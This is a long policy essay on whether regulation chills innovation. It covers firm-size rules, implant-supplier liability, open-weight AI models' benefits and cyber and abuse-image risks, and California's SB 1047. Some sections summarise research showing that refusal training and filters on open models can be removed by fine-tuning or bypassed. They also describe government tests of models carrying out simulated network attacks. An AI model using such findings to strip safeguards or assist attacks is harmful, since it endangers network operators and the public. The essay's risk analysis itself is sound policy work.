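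Normally the number of firms declines smoothly with size, so there are slightly fewer with 50 employees than with 49. In France, firms bunch just below 50 employees, and there is a gap just above. Nothing about technology or customers changes with the fiftieth employee, so the rules that start at 50 must be holding these firms back. The size of the bunch indicates how much profit they will give up to avoid those rules.

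The same reasoning applies to invention. Larger firms are more likely to patent, but the share that do so dips just below the 50-employee threshold. A company with 48 employees that invents something successful will need to hire, and the extra obligations will reduce its gain from the invention. The dip alone would be weak evidence, because firms with good ideas might grow past 50 while less inventive firms stay below it. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen therefore studied how firms responded when their export markets expanded. Firms usually invent more when their market grows, but this response was weaker among firms just below the threshold.

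Using a model of the whole economy, they estimate that the rules were equivalent to a tax of about 2.5 per cent on profits and reduced total innovation by 5.7 per cent (5.4 per cent in an earlier version of the paper). Four-fifths of the loss came from firms innovating less intensively, including firms far above 50 employees, where bunching provides no direct evidence. The dip is well established, but the 5.7 per cent estimate depends on the model being right about large firms.

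The loss was limited to incremental inventions, judged by how often later patents cited them and how new the wording of their patents was. The Cato Institute, in a research brief on the study, suggests that a firm willing to cross the threshold wants an invention successful enough to help it grow well beyond 50 employees. This is only partly reassuring for AI, because much of the work people do with open models is incremental, such as fine-tuning one for a new language, and a person doing that expects no large reward that would justify a fixed legal cost.

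### Suing the supplier

The best evidence on liability comes from medical implants. In the 1980s a small Texas company, Vitek, sold jaw implants that contained Teflon, and many broke up inside patients. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, so patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant and had far more money. Around the same time, thousands of women were suing over silicone breast implants, which alarmed other suppliers of raw materials.

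DuPont won nearly all of its cases, but defending them cost tens of millions of dollars. It then stopped selling materials to makers of permanent implants, as did other large suppliers. The decision made commercial sense. If a supplier earns $100,000 a year from implant makers and has a 1 per cent chance each year of a $50 million legal bill, its expected legal cost is $500,000 a year. Higher prices might have covered the risk, but implant makers bought so little that large suppliers had no reason to negotiate.

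The withdrawal also affected companies that made neither jaw nor breast implants, such as makers of heart valves and artificial blood vessels. They couldn't easily switch materials, because a new one required new safety tests and regulatory approval. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, Galasso and Luo compared patents on implants with patents on other medical devices, which did not depend on the same suppliers in the same way. After 1990, implant patents fell by roughly a third relative to the others. The suppliers' own patenting of plastics hardly changed, since implants were a tiny part of their market, so a study of only the companies being sued would have found no harm to innovation.

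A similar suit could arise in AI. If a start-up builds a medical chatbot on another company's model, the chatbot gives dangerous advice, and the start-up has no money, the patient's lawyer would look for a defendant that does, such as the model's developer. The parallel is closest for a developer that gives its weights away. It earns even less from the start-up than DuPont earned from Vitek, so a small legal risk could be enough to make it stop publishing.

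The comparison with Teflon fails in other respects. Teflon was a standard plastic that Vitek chose to use in jaw implants, whereas a model produces the words that hurt the patient. Its developer chose the training data, ran the tests and may know about the danger. DuPont could do little to make an implant safer except refuse to supply the Teflon, but a developer can improve the model. A company whose whole business is AI also can't drop its customers as DuPont did. If a developer did stop publishing weights, a start-up could keep using the copy it had, or often switch to a competitor's model, so the loss would come gradually as the old models fell behind.

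Galasso and Luo measured patents, not patients. Some of the implants that nobody invented after 1990 might have been as bad as Vitek's.

Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998. A company that supplies raw materials or parts for an implant can get an early dismissal from a lawsuit, unless it also made or sold the implant or what it supplied did not meet the agreed specifications. This removed most of the cost of defending hopeless cases. Patients can still sue the manufacturer, and a court may bring the supplier back after judgment if the supplier's own negligence or deliberate wrongdoing caused the harm.

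A similar shield for AI developers would need an equivalent of those specifications. A buyer can order plastic of a stated purity and strength, and a laboratory can check it. Nobody can yet write such a specification for a general-purpose model, which might pass every test its developer published and still give lethal advice to one patient in a million. A shield based only on documentation would give developers a reason to promise very little.

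Suppliers withdrew because their possible losses were far out of proportion to their sales, so the scale of liability mattered more than its existence. *Regulation and Innovation*, a 2025 review by Abdul-Rahman and Nafizah for the British government's innovation agency, similarly cites older work suggesting that strict liability may deter radical inventions, while moderate liability can encourage innovation by making customers more confident in new products.

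### Uncertainty

DuPont's experience also shows that a company can win in court and still decide the risk is not worth it. Vinals Musquera and Brennen (2026) make a broader argument of this kind in *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, written for the Brookings Institution. They find mixed evidence on regulation itself, but much more consistent evidence that unclear or changeable rules discourage investment, especially for small firms.

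The reasoning is that much research spending cannot be recovered. Suppose a laboratory can spend $10 million on a project that will be worth $16 million if next year's law is mild and $6 million if it is strict, with equal chances. The project is worth $11 million on average, so starting now gains an average of $1 million. If the laboratory waits and starts only under the mild law, it gains $6 million half the time, or $3 million on average. Waiting is therefore better if the delay costs less than $2 million. If the law were already settled and made the project worth $11 million, the laboratory would start at once, even though the average value is the same.

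Vinals Musquera and Brennen cite a study of American medical devices that fits this account. The first device of a new kind spent about a third longer in the approval process than later ones, and the delay shrank when regulators published objective guidance.

Their title is stronger than their evidence, however, because they reviewed other people's studies and did not measure uncertainty and strictness on a common scale. In the example, a law that was certain to be strict would remove the uncertainty but also end the project. A clear rule is better than an equally strict vague one, but a clear ban can do more damage than a vague threat. Clarity can also conflict with flexibility. In *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation*, Meyers and de Streel (2026) want rules that set demanding goals and let firms choose how to meet them, backed by official guidance that gives firms a real safe harbour.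 Without that guidance, a small firm may not know whether its chosen method is legal. Amazon, Microsoft and several regulators supported the project at their think tank, the Centre on Regulation in Europe, but Meyers and de Streel also warn that large incumbents may use the cause of innovation to attack rules that protect competition.

### What carries over to AI research

The nearest thing to evidence about regulating research comes from medicine. According to a study described in UCLA Anderson Review, clinical trials subject to the GDPR took longer, were less likely to finish and covered fewer diseases than earlier trials. Drug developers formed fewer new partnerships and worked more with existing partners, which left young firms out. The law affected these products while they were still in development because researchers needed personal data.

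An AI rule that worked the same way would probably have similar effects. If every university group had to document the possible misuse of each new training method, a promising idea would take about as much work to document as a useless one, and the app study suggests nobody could reliably tell them apart. A large laboratory might also be less willing to work with an unknown doctoral student whose paperwork it would have to check.

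The size of these effects is not a guide to the size of the effects of AI regulation. The GDPR applies to almost every business that has customers in Europe, and it restricts the use of personal data, which many of them need. A duty to test models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train would apply to a few companies, most of which already run such tests, and they could keep using the same data and methods. Few developers would be close enough to such a threshold to bunch below it as French firms do, although more would be if the threshold stayed fixed while training budgets grew.

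The implant study is more relevant to the release of AI models than to research. Lawsuits against AI developers would be unlikely to stop a student from testing a new training method, just as implant lawsuits did not stop chemists from inventing plastics. But they could lead developers to stop releasing the free models the student needs for the test.

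## What openly released models have added to innovation and to risk

Few students can train a large model, so a student with a new training method usually tests it on one that a company has openly released. The evidence that these models help research and business is mostly examples and adoption counts, while the evidence that they add to risk comes mostly from tests, with one clear exception in image generation.

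### What people do with published weights

Interpretability researchers examine the activity inside a model to try to work out how it reaches its answers. A hosted model returns only the answers, so outsiders need the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* points out that after the Chinese company DeepSeek published its model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, independent researchers could do safety research on a model close to the best in the world. Without that release, only the leading developers' staff and outsiders they admitted could have done that work.

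Open weights also let people build things that no company would sell them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Its licence keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. It also describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a phone signal, because the model is small enough to run on the handset. Mozilla campaigns for openness and had reason to choose appealing cases, but it is hard to see who would have served either group through a hosted model. However, both cases involve small, specialised models, so they are a good reason not to burden the release of a crop-disease model but only weak evidence for releasing one that can break into a corporate network.

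Privacy is a more general benefit of open weights, for banks as well as hospitals. Some developers let customers fine-tune hosted models, so adapting a model does not always require open weights. But the developer decides which changes to allow and when to retire the hosted model. A researcher with a downloaded copy can repeat the same experiment years later.

### Adoption, price and the capability gap

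Hugging Face had more than two million public models by 2025, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026). *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that the code-sharing site GitHub counted nearly 150,000 open generative-AI projects in 2024, 98 per cent more than a year earlier. GitHub also reported a surge of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America. Like counts of new firms, these figures don't distinguish serious projects from trivial ones.

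Heavy commercial use of open models came later. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, which is surely an exaggeration. But they think the open models of summer 2026 can do many of the coding tasks that businesses pay the American developer Anthropic for. By then Fireworks, a company that runs open models for customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. OpenAI's programming interface handled half as many at the end of March, but that figure is several months older and excludes ChatGPT.

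In September 2026 Mozilla reported that the best open model scored three points below the leading closed one on a general index of capability, at 60 per cent of the price. That discount is useful but small compared with the overall fall in AI prices. Gomes cites an estimate that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, fell more than 280-fold in the two years to October 2024. Competition from open models may have caused some of that fall, but nobody seems to have measured how much.

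*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the best figures on the capability gap between open-weight and proprietary models. For each major open-weight release, Raschka measured the time from when a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score to when the weights became public.

| Open-weight model | Weights published | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
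| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 |

The gap does not narrow steadily across these figures. It also grows each day until the next release, so K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by 3 December. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, which would make the true gap longer. The gap also varies by subject. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry finds that it is wider in hacking than in most of these overall figures.

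With a gap of a few months between the best hosted models and open ones, a researcher with no budget can work with something close to the state of the art. But when a dangerous ability appears in a hosted model, defenders have only those few months to prepare before open models have it too.

Evidence on the economic value of openly released models is thin. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of open-weight models and relied on comparisons, such as an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2 per cent to national incomes in the long run. The comparison with software is loose because programmers can read, correct and recombine open-source code line by line, but cannot do this with weights. No one has yet compared similar firms with and without access to open models, as the French employment study did for firm-size rules.

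### What stays concentrated

Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of an article in MIT Technology Review. One objection is that publishing weights does not give others the means to train such models. The United States received 72 per cent of the AI computing power installed worldwide since 2022, and China about 10 per cent, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*. Gomes cites a survey that found public cloud services with the specialised chips AI needs in only 30 countries.

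Running the largest models also takes a lot of hardware. Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion weights. Even at one byte each, they fill almost 3 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary office server has, so most people who use such a model will rent it from a host. But unlike customers of a closed model, they can change hosts.

Data is no better distributed. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the training data information called for by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open source. Outsiders can adapt these models but cannot rebuild them or check what went into them. Outsiders also depend on a handful of companies to keep publishing models, and any of those companies could keep its next one private.

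Gomes, who opposes restrictions on open weights, accepts much of this. A country that can cheaply run someone else's model has not gained the ability to train its own. He replies that smaller versions of these models run on conventional servers, and that without them poorer countries would depend entirely on foreign hosts. That seems right. Open release reduces developers' control over people who use existing models, but it does little to increase the number of people who can build new ones.

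### Marginal risk: a worked comparison

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out a procedure for assessing marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models, search engines and other tools. An analyst names the threat, describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models, and looks for evidence that open models increase that risk. The analyst then considers how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied this procedure to earlier studies of misuse and found that most had skipped some of the steps. For threats such as cyberattacks, how much risk open models added could not be determined from the research of the time.

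Government tests now allow a rough estimate of how well openly released models can carry out cyberattacks. In July 2026, the British and American government testing bodies jointly examined the open-weight model Kimi K3 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model for such work a month earlier, reached step 11, while the leading American hosted models reached 28.5 with their safeguards switched off. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the two best hosted models did so in six and seven.

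Suppose 100 attackers each try once to break into a network like this, and the safeguards on hosted models stop 95 of them. The other five use a hosted model and succeed about three times in total, whether or not K3 exists. K3 gives each of the 95 a one-in-ten chance of success, so if they had no other tool that worked, its release adds 9.5 successful attacks on average.

In general, the number of added attacks is *N* × *b* × (*k* − *g*), where *N* is the number of attackers, *b* is the share of them that hosted safeguards stop, *k* is their success rate with the new model, and *g* is their success rate with the next-best tool available to them. If attackers already succeeded one time in 20 with an older open model, K3 would add 4.75 attacks rather than 9.5. If no older tool worked but hosted safeguards stopped only half the attackers, K3 would add 5.

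An open release therefore adds more risk when hosted models have better safeguards. Those safeguards are imperfect, as critics of restriction say. Gomes notes that researchers have removed the safety training from hosted models through the developers' own fine-tuning services. But a host can watch for this and close the user's account.

The estimate is uncertain. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate from under 1 per cent to over 40 per cent. No one was defending the simulated network, and the model started with access that a real attacker would have to gain. A free tool might also attract people who would not otherwise have tried an attack, which would raise *N*. The calculation leaves out defenders, who can use the same model to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers do.

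The choice of baseline is a bigger problem than any of these numbers. If each developer compares its model with the best open model already available, every release can look like a small step, even though the steps add up quickly. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that at the end of 2025 every publicly evaluated model scored zero on CyScenarioBench, a test of long cyberattacks. Measuring every release against what attackers could do on a fixed date would capture the total change, but would attribute everyone's progress to the latest developer. A regulator probably needs both figures, the first to judge a particular release and the second to judge whether society's defences are keeping up.

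### The advice of 2024 and the models of 2026

The US government's main study of the benefits and risks of open models is *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, published in July 2024 by NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency. After receiving 332 public comments, the agency concluded that the evidence was insufficient either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government hold off on restrictions while it collected evidence, tracked how far open models lagged behind proprietary ones, and prepared to limit access if the risks grew.

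NTIA's conclusion was a judgement about the evidence in 2024, though people often treat it as an endorsement of open release. NTIA also admitted the main weakness of its approach, which is that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after someone had released a model with a dangerous ability.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish by itself. The company gave access only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. In September Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.3 had similar abilities and that simple techniques usually got past its safeguards. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI,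 but they acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help defenders.

Independent work supports the main finding. The research group Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox, a browser with over 200 million users. When programmers fix a security flaw in Firefox, the fix becomes public before the updated browser reaches everyone, and it can reveal the flaw. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Human experts could exploit such flaws long before AI, so AI mainly lowers the cost and increases the number of people who could do it. Browser makers can respond by delivering updates faster, which is the kind of defence Kapoor and colleagues wanted analysts to consider, but a hospital with old equipment and a small technical staff would find that much harder.

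It is less clear how much damage open models have done outside tests. Some people called October 2026 "Black October" because so many critical software flaws were disclosed that month. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, treats the month as when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise, but he also sees the strain on emergency security teams as a sign that the system is working. Disclosures rise when defenders search harder, so a record month does not by itself measure harm, and many of the best tools for finding flaws are hosted models rather than open ones. Still, the lack of evidence that supported NTIA's 2024 advice no longer describes cyber risk well.

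### Harm from open image models

The clearest documented harm from openly released models is synthetic child sexual abuse material. Modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making it, according to research cited in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

Here the evidence on marginal risk comes from offenders' actual behavior rather than simulations. They could try to misuse hosted services or edit photographs by hand, but they mostly choose open models. This does not show how much of the material they would have made without open models, but it is hard to believe they would have made all of it. Offenders also usually use altered copies of these models, so a rule that applied only to the original developer would not cover whoever altered them.

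Developers could have done more before training. Among the image and video models people most often use for deepfakes, only two had technical reports that mentioned removing unsafe material from the training data.

Nothing comparable has happened with biological weapons or other mass-casualty attacks. As of July 2025, Özcan and colleagues knew of no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but they warned against treating that as proof of safety. That caution is reasonable because the models most relevant to these risks are also the newest and have had the least time to be misused.

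### Testing and filtering before release

OpenAI tried to measure the worst-case risk of its open-weight gpt-oss models before publishing them in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues acted as a skilled, well-funded attacker would, training gpt-oss further to make it as capable as they could in biology and hacking. They then compared the result with existing hosted and open models.

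The altered model did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had already rated below its "High" danger threshold in both subjects. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it did not advance the frontier by much. OpenAI used these results in deciding to publish the weights.

The design was sound because it tested what an attacker could turn the model into, while most developers test only the model they upload. The comparison with o3 showed whether the altered model crossed a fixed threshold, though OpenAI had set that threshold itself, and the comparison with open models estimated marginal risk. But the result applied only to the models and training methods of August 2025, and better methods of altering the weights could make it outdated.

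Moonshot went further with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 by trying to reduce the model's hacking ability as well as measure it. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data so that the release would not extend what freely available models could do. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026), a Reuters report, says the company announced the change amid growing fear of AI-driven hacking. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with the material left in solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, the released version 81 per cent and its predecessor, K3, 33.3 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

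Moonshot also trained a version without the filtering, so it could isolate the filtering's effect. Filtering doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. The rest probably came from general programming skill, which Moonshot did not want to remove. That skill brought K3.1 Pro within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test.

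Whether 81 per cent is safe depends on the model it is compared with. DeepSeek's rival open model, V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7 per cent on the same test, almost five points more than the released Kimi. The unfiltered Kimi would have beaten V4.1-Flash by almost five points. By that comparison, Moonshot achieved its aim and added little or no marginal risk in this area. But the released model was more than twice as successful at exploiting flaws as Moonshot's own K3, published about three months earlier.

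### Which safeguards survive release

People with a model's weights can remove many of its safeguards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reviews the safeguards that remain, and the table summarises its findings.

| Safeguard | What happens once the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Filters that check requests and answers | Users can simply leave them out |
| Training the model to refuse | A little further training can undo it |
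| Training designed to resist tampering | It raises the cost, but outside testers have overcome it, and stronger versions tend to damage the model's general knowledge |
| Removing dangerous material before training | It lasts longest, at least for whole fields of science |
| Hidden marks that identify a model | Ordinary changes to the model can make them undetectable |

Filtering the training data works best because training a model on new information is harder than getting it to output what it has already learned. In one experiment, filtering greatly reduced a model's knowledge of dangerous biology and took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training, though it also removed many harmless documents. The model was still not safe in every setting, because it could answer questions on the subject when researchers gave it a relevant textbook or paper. OpenAI also tried a form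 of filtering on gpt-oss, but it did not work.

Hacking is a harder case than biology, because attackers and defenders need nearly the same knowledge. The review listed this as an unsolved problem, and Moonshot's modest result suggests it still is. It is also unknown whether larger models, which may be able to work out dangerous facts from harmless ones, need more thorough filtering.

Developers disclose little about their safety precautions. The review examined the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded families of open-weight language models from 2025. Six mentioned filtering or otherwise curating data for safety, and only gpt-oss came with a test of what happens when someone tampers with the model. None mentioned training to resist tampering, a staged release, or a way to trace copies. Some developers may have taken precautions they did not describe, but a court or regulator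 would have had little evidence of them.

Developers have little incentive to build lasting safeguards, because these cost money, may make the model slightly worse and mostly benefit other people. Outsiders could do some of the testing, but some major developers of open-weight models do not protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and a few use their licence terms to discourage tests of their safeguards.

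## California's SB 1047: duties before training and responsibility for modified copies

In 2024 California's legislature tried to turn such precautions into legal duties. Senate Bill 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco, would have required developers of the largest models to plan for safety before training began and, in some cases, to take responsibility for what other people did to their models afterwards. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. By then it had set off a long public argument over whether the law should regulate uses of AI and leave research alone, though much of it concerned wording that the final text no longer contained.

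### Which models the bill covered

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) placed its duties on anyone who trained a "covered model". A new model counted as covered if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud-computing prices. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, created another covered model and took on a developer's duties for it. From 2027, a state agency could change the operation thresholds, but only the legislature could change the dollar thresholds, apart from yearly inflation adjustments.

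The cost test would have kept smaller firms outside the law as computing got cheaper. Suppose $1 million buys 10²⁴ operations, so that a run of 10²⁶ costs $100 million. If prices halve, the same run costs $50 million and the bill no longer applies. In a June 2024 letter published by the International Center for Law & Economics (2024), the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, and several allies objected that a company that trained early would stay under the law permanently, while a competitor could train a similar model six months later and have no duties under it. The objection is fair, and it should worry supporters of regulation too, since the cheaper model would be just as dangerous. No later amendment addressed the problem.

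### Duties, harms and penalties

Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft, including by skilled and well-funded attackers, and had to be able to shut it down. It also had to write a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted version, and put senior staff in charge of following it. The protocol had to include a procedure for testing whether the model or altered copies of it posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". That procedure had to consider the effects of someone fine-tuning the model or removing its safeguards.

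Before a developer released a model, or used it for anything beyond training and testing, the bill also required it to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, keep records that would let outsiders repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. The developer could not release a model that still posed an unreasonable risk. No agency had to approve the release, so the bill did not create a licensing system like the one Bernstein challenged. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year, and developers would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General.

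The bill defined critical harm to include mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The definition also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable severity also counted. An attack that cost one hospital a few million dollars would have been far below this threshold, but the hospital could still have sued under ordinary law, which the bill left in place.

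The bill's definition of "critical harm" excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources "other than a covered model" or a copy of one. This was a form of marginal-risk test, with the unusual feature that other covered models did not count toward the baseline. A developer could not have excused its release by pointing out that a rival's large open model already gave the same instructions for making a weapon. At least for dangerous information, this would have stopped developers from citing one another's releases to make each new increase in risk look small.

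A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, the standard used in negligence, would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with other developers' protocols, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. None of these factors was conclusive, so a good protocol would not by itself have protected a developer from liability. Ramakrishnan identified the problem that fear of lawsuits discourages developers from studying their own models. The bill would have eased this problem by counting careful study in a developer's favour.

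Only the Attorney General could sue under the main provisions. If a violation caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or an imminent threat to public safety, the maximum fine was 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30 per cent for later violations. If that computing cost $200 million, the maximum would be $20 million, then $60 million. The state could also seek damages, which after a catastrophe would probably have been far larger than the fine. The bill required such harm or an imminent threat only for fines, so the Attorney General could have asked a court to order a developer to comply before either occurred. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) instead describes the state as unable to sue until critical harm was imminent or had happened.

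### One model and its copies

Suppose a company called Heron spends $200 million training a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, tests it and publishes the weights. At the prices above, $1 million buys 10²⁴ operations.

| What someone does with Heron's model | Who has a developer's duties for the result |
|---|---|
| Runs an unaltered copy | Heron |
| Fine-tunes it for $5,000 to remove its refusals | Heron, on the usual reading of the bill |
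| Fine-tunes it for $12 million (1.2 × 10²⁵ operations) | Heron, because the run used too few operations |
| Fine-tunes it for $40 million (4 × 10²⁵ operations) | The company that fine-tuned it |

The person who spends $5,000 has no duties under the bill, though criminal law and ordinary civil law still apply to him. If an attacker then uses the altered copy to bring down a power grid, the Attorney General can sue Heron. The state must show that Heron broke one of its duties, for example by releasing the model without reasonable safeguards, and that its model caused or "materially enabled" the harm. Calvin, writing for one of the bill's sponsors in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, explains that Heron would not be responsible if the attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch.

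This part of the bill was carelessly drafted. Its list of "derivatives" included copies fine-tuned with fewer than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, but only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excluded a copy fine-tuned for $5,000, the kind most people were arguing about. Heron's lawyers would have pointed this out, but they would probably have lost, because Heron still had to test for the effects of fine-tuning regardless of how much the fine-tuning cost, the original model could itself have "materially enabled" the harm, and courts were instructed to interpret the bill liberally.

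Heron also could not have used its licence to shift its liability under the bill to others, because the bill would have voided any contract term that did so in exchange for access to the model. Heron could have kept terms forbidding illegal use, which developers of open-weight models often rely on, but these would not have transferred its legal responsibility to whoever downloaded the weights.

Gandhi's *Setting the Record Straight*, written for Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill, says that responsibility for the $40 million version would shift from the original developer to the fine-tuner. Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, agrees in his close reading, *Guide to SB 1047*. The fine-tuner would certainly have had a developer's duties. It is less certain that Heron would have been free of its own duties, since no clause released it and its protocol had to consider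 whether someone might use its model to create another dangerous one.

Small changes by different people would not have combined to transfer responsibility away from Heron. If ten groups in turn had each spent $4 million modifying the model, none would have become a developer, and Heron would still have been responsible for the result. Leaving cheaply modified copies with the company that paid for the original training spared hobbyists entirely, but it also made Heron responsible for changes it could not see and could prevent only by making the model safer in advance or keeping the weights private.

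### The case for regulating uses

*Regulating Machine Learning Open-Source Software* (Ostrowski, 2024), a paper for the Abundance Institute, does not discuss SB 1047 but argues generally that liability should fall on whoever uses a model, because that party decides how much depends on it. Under this rule, if a charity publishes a model that tracks moving objects and a car company builds it into a self-driving car, the car company would pay for a crash. Existing agencies already regulate cars and medical devices. Banks can also verify callers' identities more cheaply than the developer of a voice model can check every recording people make with it.

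This works well when a business stands between the model and the victim, but badly for the attack on the power grid, where the only user is the criminal. Ostrowski faces the same difficulty with families who send money after hearing a faked voice. He accepts that these families will struggle to find the fraudster, and that a company selling a deepfake service could screen for scams more cheaply than they could. But he replies that developers of open models cannot easily do such screening. That is a good reason to expect that a legal duty would hurt these developers, but without one the family has nobody to sue.

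Andrew Ng, a former head of the Google Brain research group, said in TIME magazine, as quoted by VentureBeat, that the bill made the fundamental mistake of regulating a general-purpose technology instead of its applications. He also thought it practically impossible for the builder of a large model to ensure that nobody would ever use it to cause $500 million of damage. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief scientist, was more worried that fewer groups would be able to develop AI. "Meta will be fine, but AI start-ups will just die," he said, as quoted in The Nation (2024), and he expected academic research on large models to end as well. LeCun knew the subject but also had an interest in the outcome, because Meta was the leading American publisher of open weights.

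Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, raised the most detailed objections. In *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm...*, Li (2024) argued that holding the original developer liable for misuse would make developers defensive, because they could not predict every use of a model. She said that the bill required a "kill switch" in every model above the threshold, and that programmers would hesitate to build on software that someone else might delete. Students who study open-weight models would suffer most, she argued. Academic models were too small for the bill to cover, but she said they would be covered if governments funded universities properly.

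Others objected to the rule on modified copies. Discussing an earlier version of the bill, Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* argued that Meta probably could not stop people from fine-tuning away its models' refusals, so the only safe course might be to publish no weights. Representative Zoe Lofgren made the same prediction in a letter released by the House Science Committee Democrats. She noted that small companies have advanced models only because bigger companies give them away. The Abundance Institute and its allies said the bill would gradually phase out open-source AI near the frontier, and objected that developers would have to rule out misuse before training a model.

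### The replies

In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, a letter to two prominent start-up investors, Wiener (2024) answered that the bill did not apply to start-ups. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and the companies that could afford them had already promised the White House that they would do safety tests. Small developers could already be sued by anyone their models harmed. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop the methods behind modern AI, endorsed the bill.

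Bengio, who also led the *International AI Safety Report*, replied directly to Li in *Yoshua Bengio: California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (Bengio, 2024), an article that Wiener's office helped to place. He said that companies should not evaluate their own work and that the cost threshold protected small firms. He also gave the example of an open model that people were using on a large scale to make child sexual abuse images, against its developer's terms, and that nobody could recall. The example shows why the decision to release matters, but the bill would not have applied to that model, because image models of the time cost far less than $100 million to train and the harm, though terrible, was not of the kind the bill defined as critical.

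The threshold is a good answer to the claim that the bill would have imposed heavy paperwork on students and small companies. A student with a new training method would have had no duties unless she spent more than $100 million on testing it, or more than $10 million on fine-tuning someone else's covered model. It does not address the objection from LeCun and Lofgren, who predicted that the student would lose the free models she works with. DuPont's customers suffered in this way when the company stopped supplying Teflon, although most of them had not been sued. Supporters could reply only that a developer who took reasonable care had little to fear, but whether that was true depended on what courts would decide.

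The bill's defenders had a stronger answer to the claim that the law should regulate only the use of models, because some dangers arise before anyone sells a product. A foreign intelligence service might steal the weights during training, or the developer might use a dangerous model internally. The bill addressed both risks by requiring developers to put security protections in place before training and to test models before using them internally. A law on applications would apply too late to prevent the theft, and the only user it could punish would be the thief.

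These duties applied to research only in a limited sense. The developer had to secure the model and have a plan, but could train any model and publish any scientific paper about it. The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA, by contrast, banned some experiments.

### What the August amendments conceded

Wiener amended the bill substantially in August 2024, partly at Anthropic's request. The table compares the main objections with these changes, which Calvin's overview describes, and with the final text.

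| Objection | Change | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| No developer can guarantee safety | "Reasonable care" replaced "reasonable assurance" | Courts would decide later what care an open release required |
| Developers could go to prison | The penalty of perjury went | Existing law on false statements to the state |
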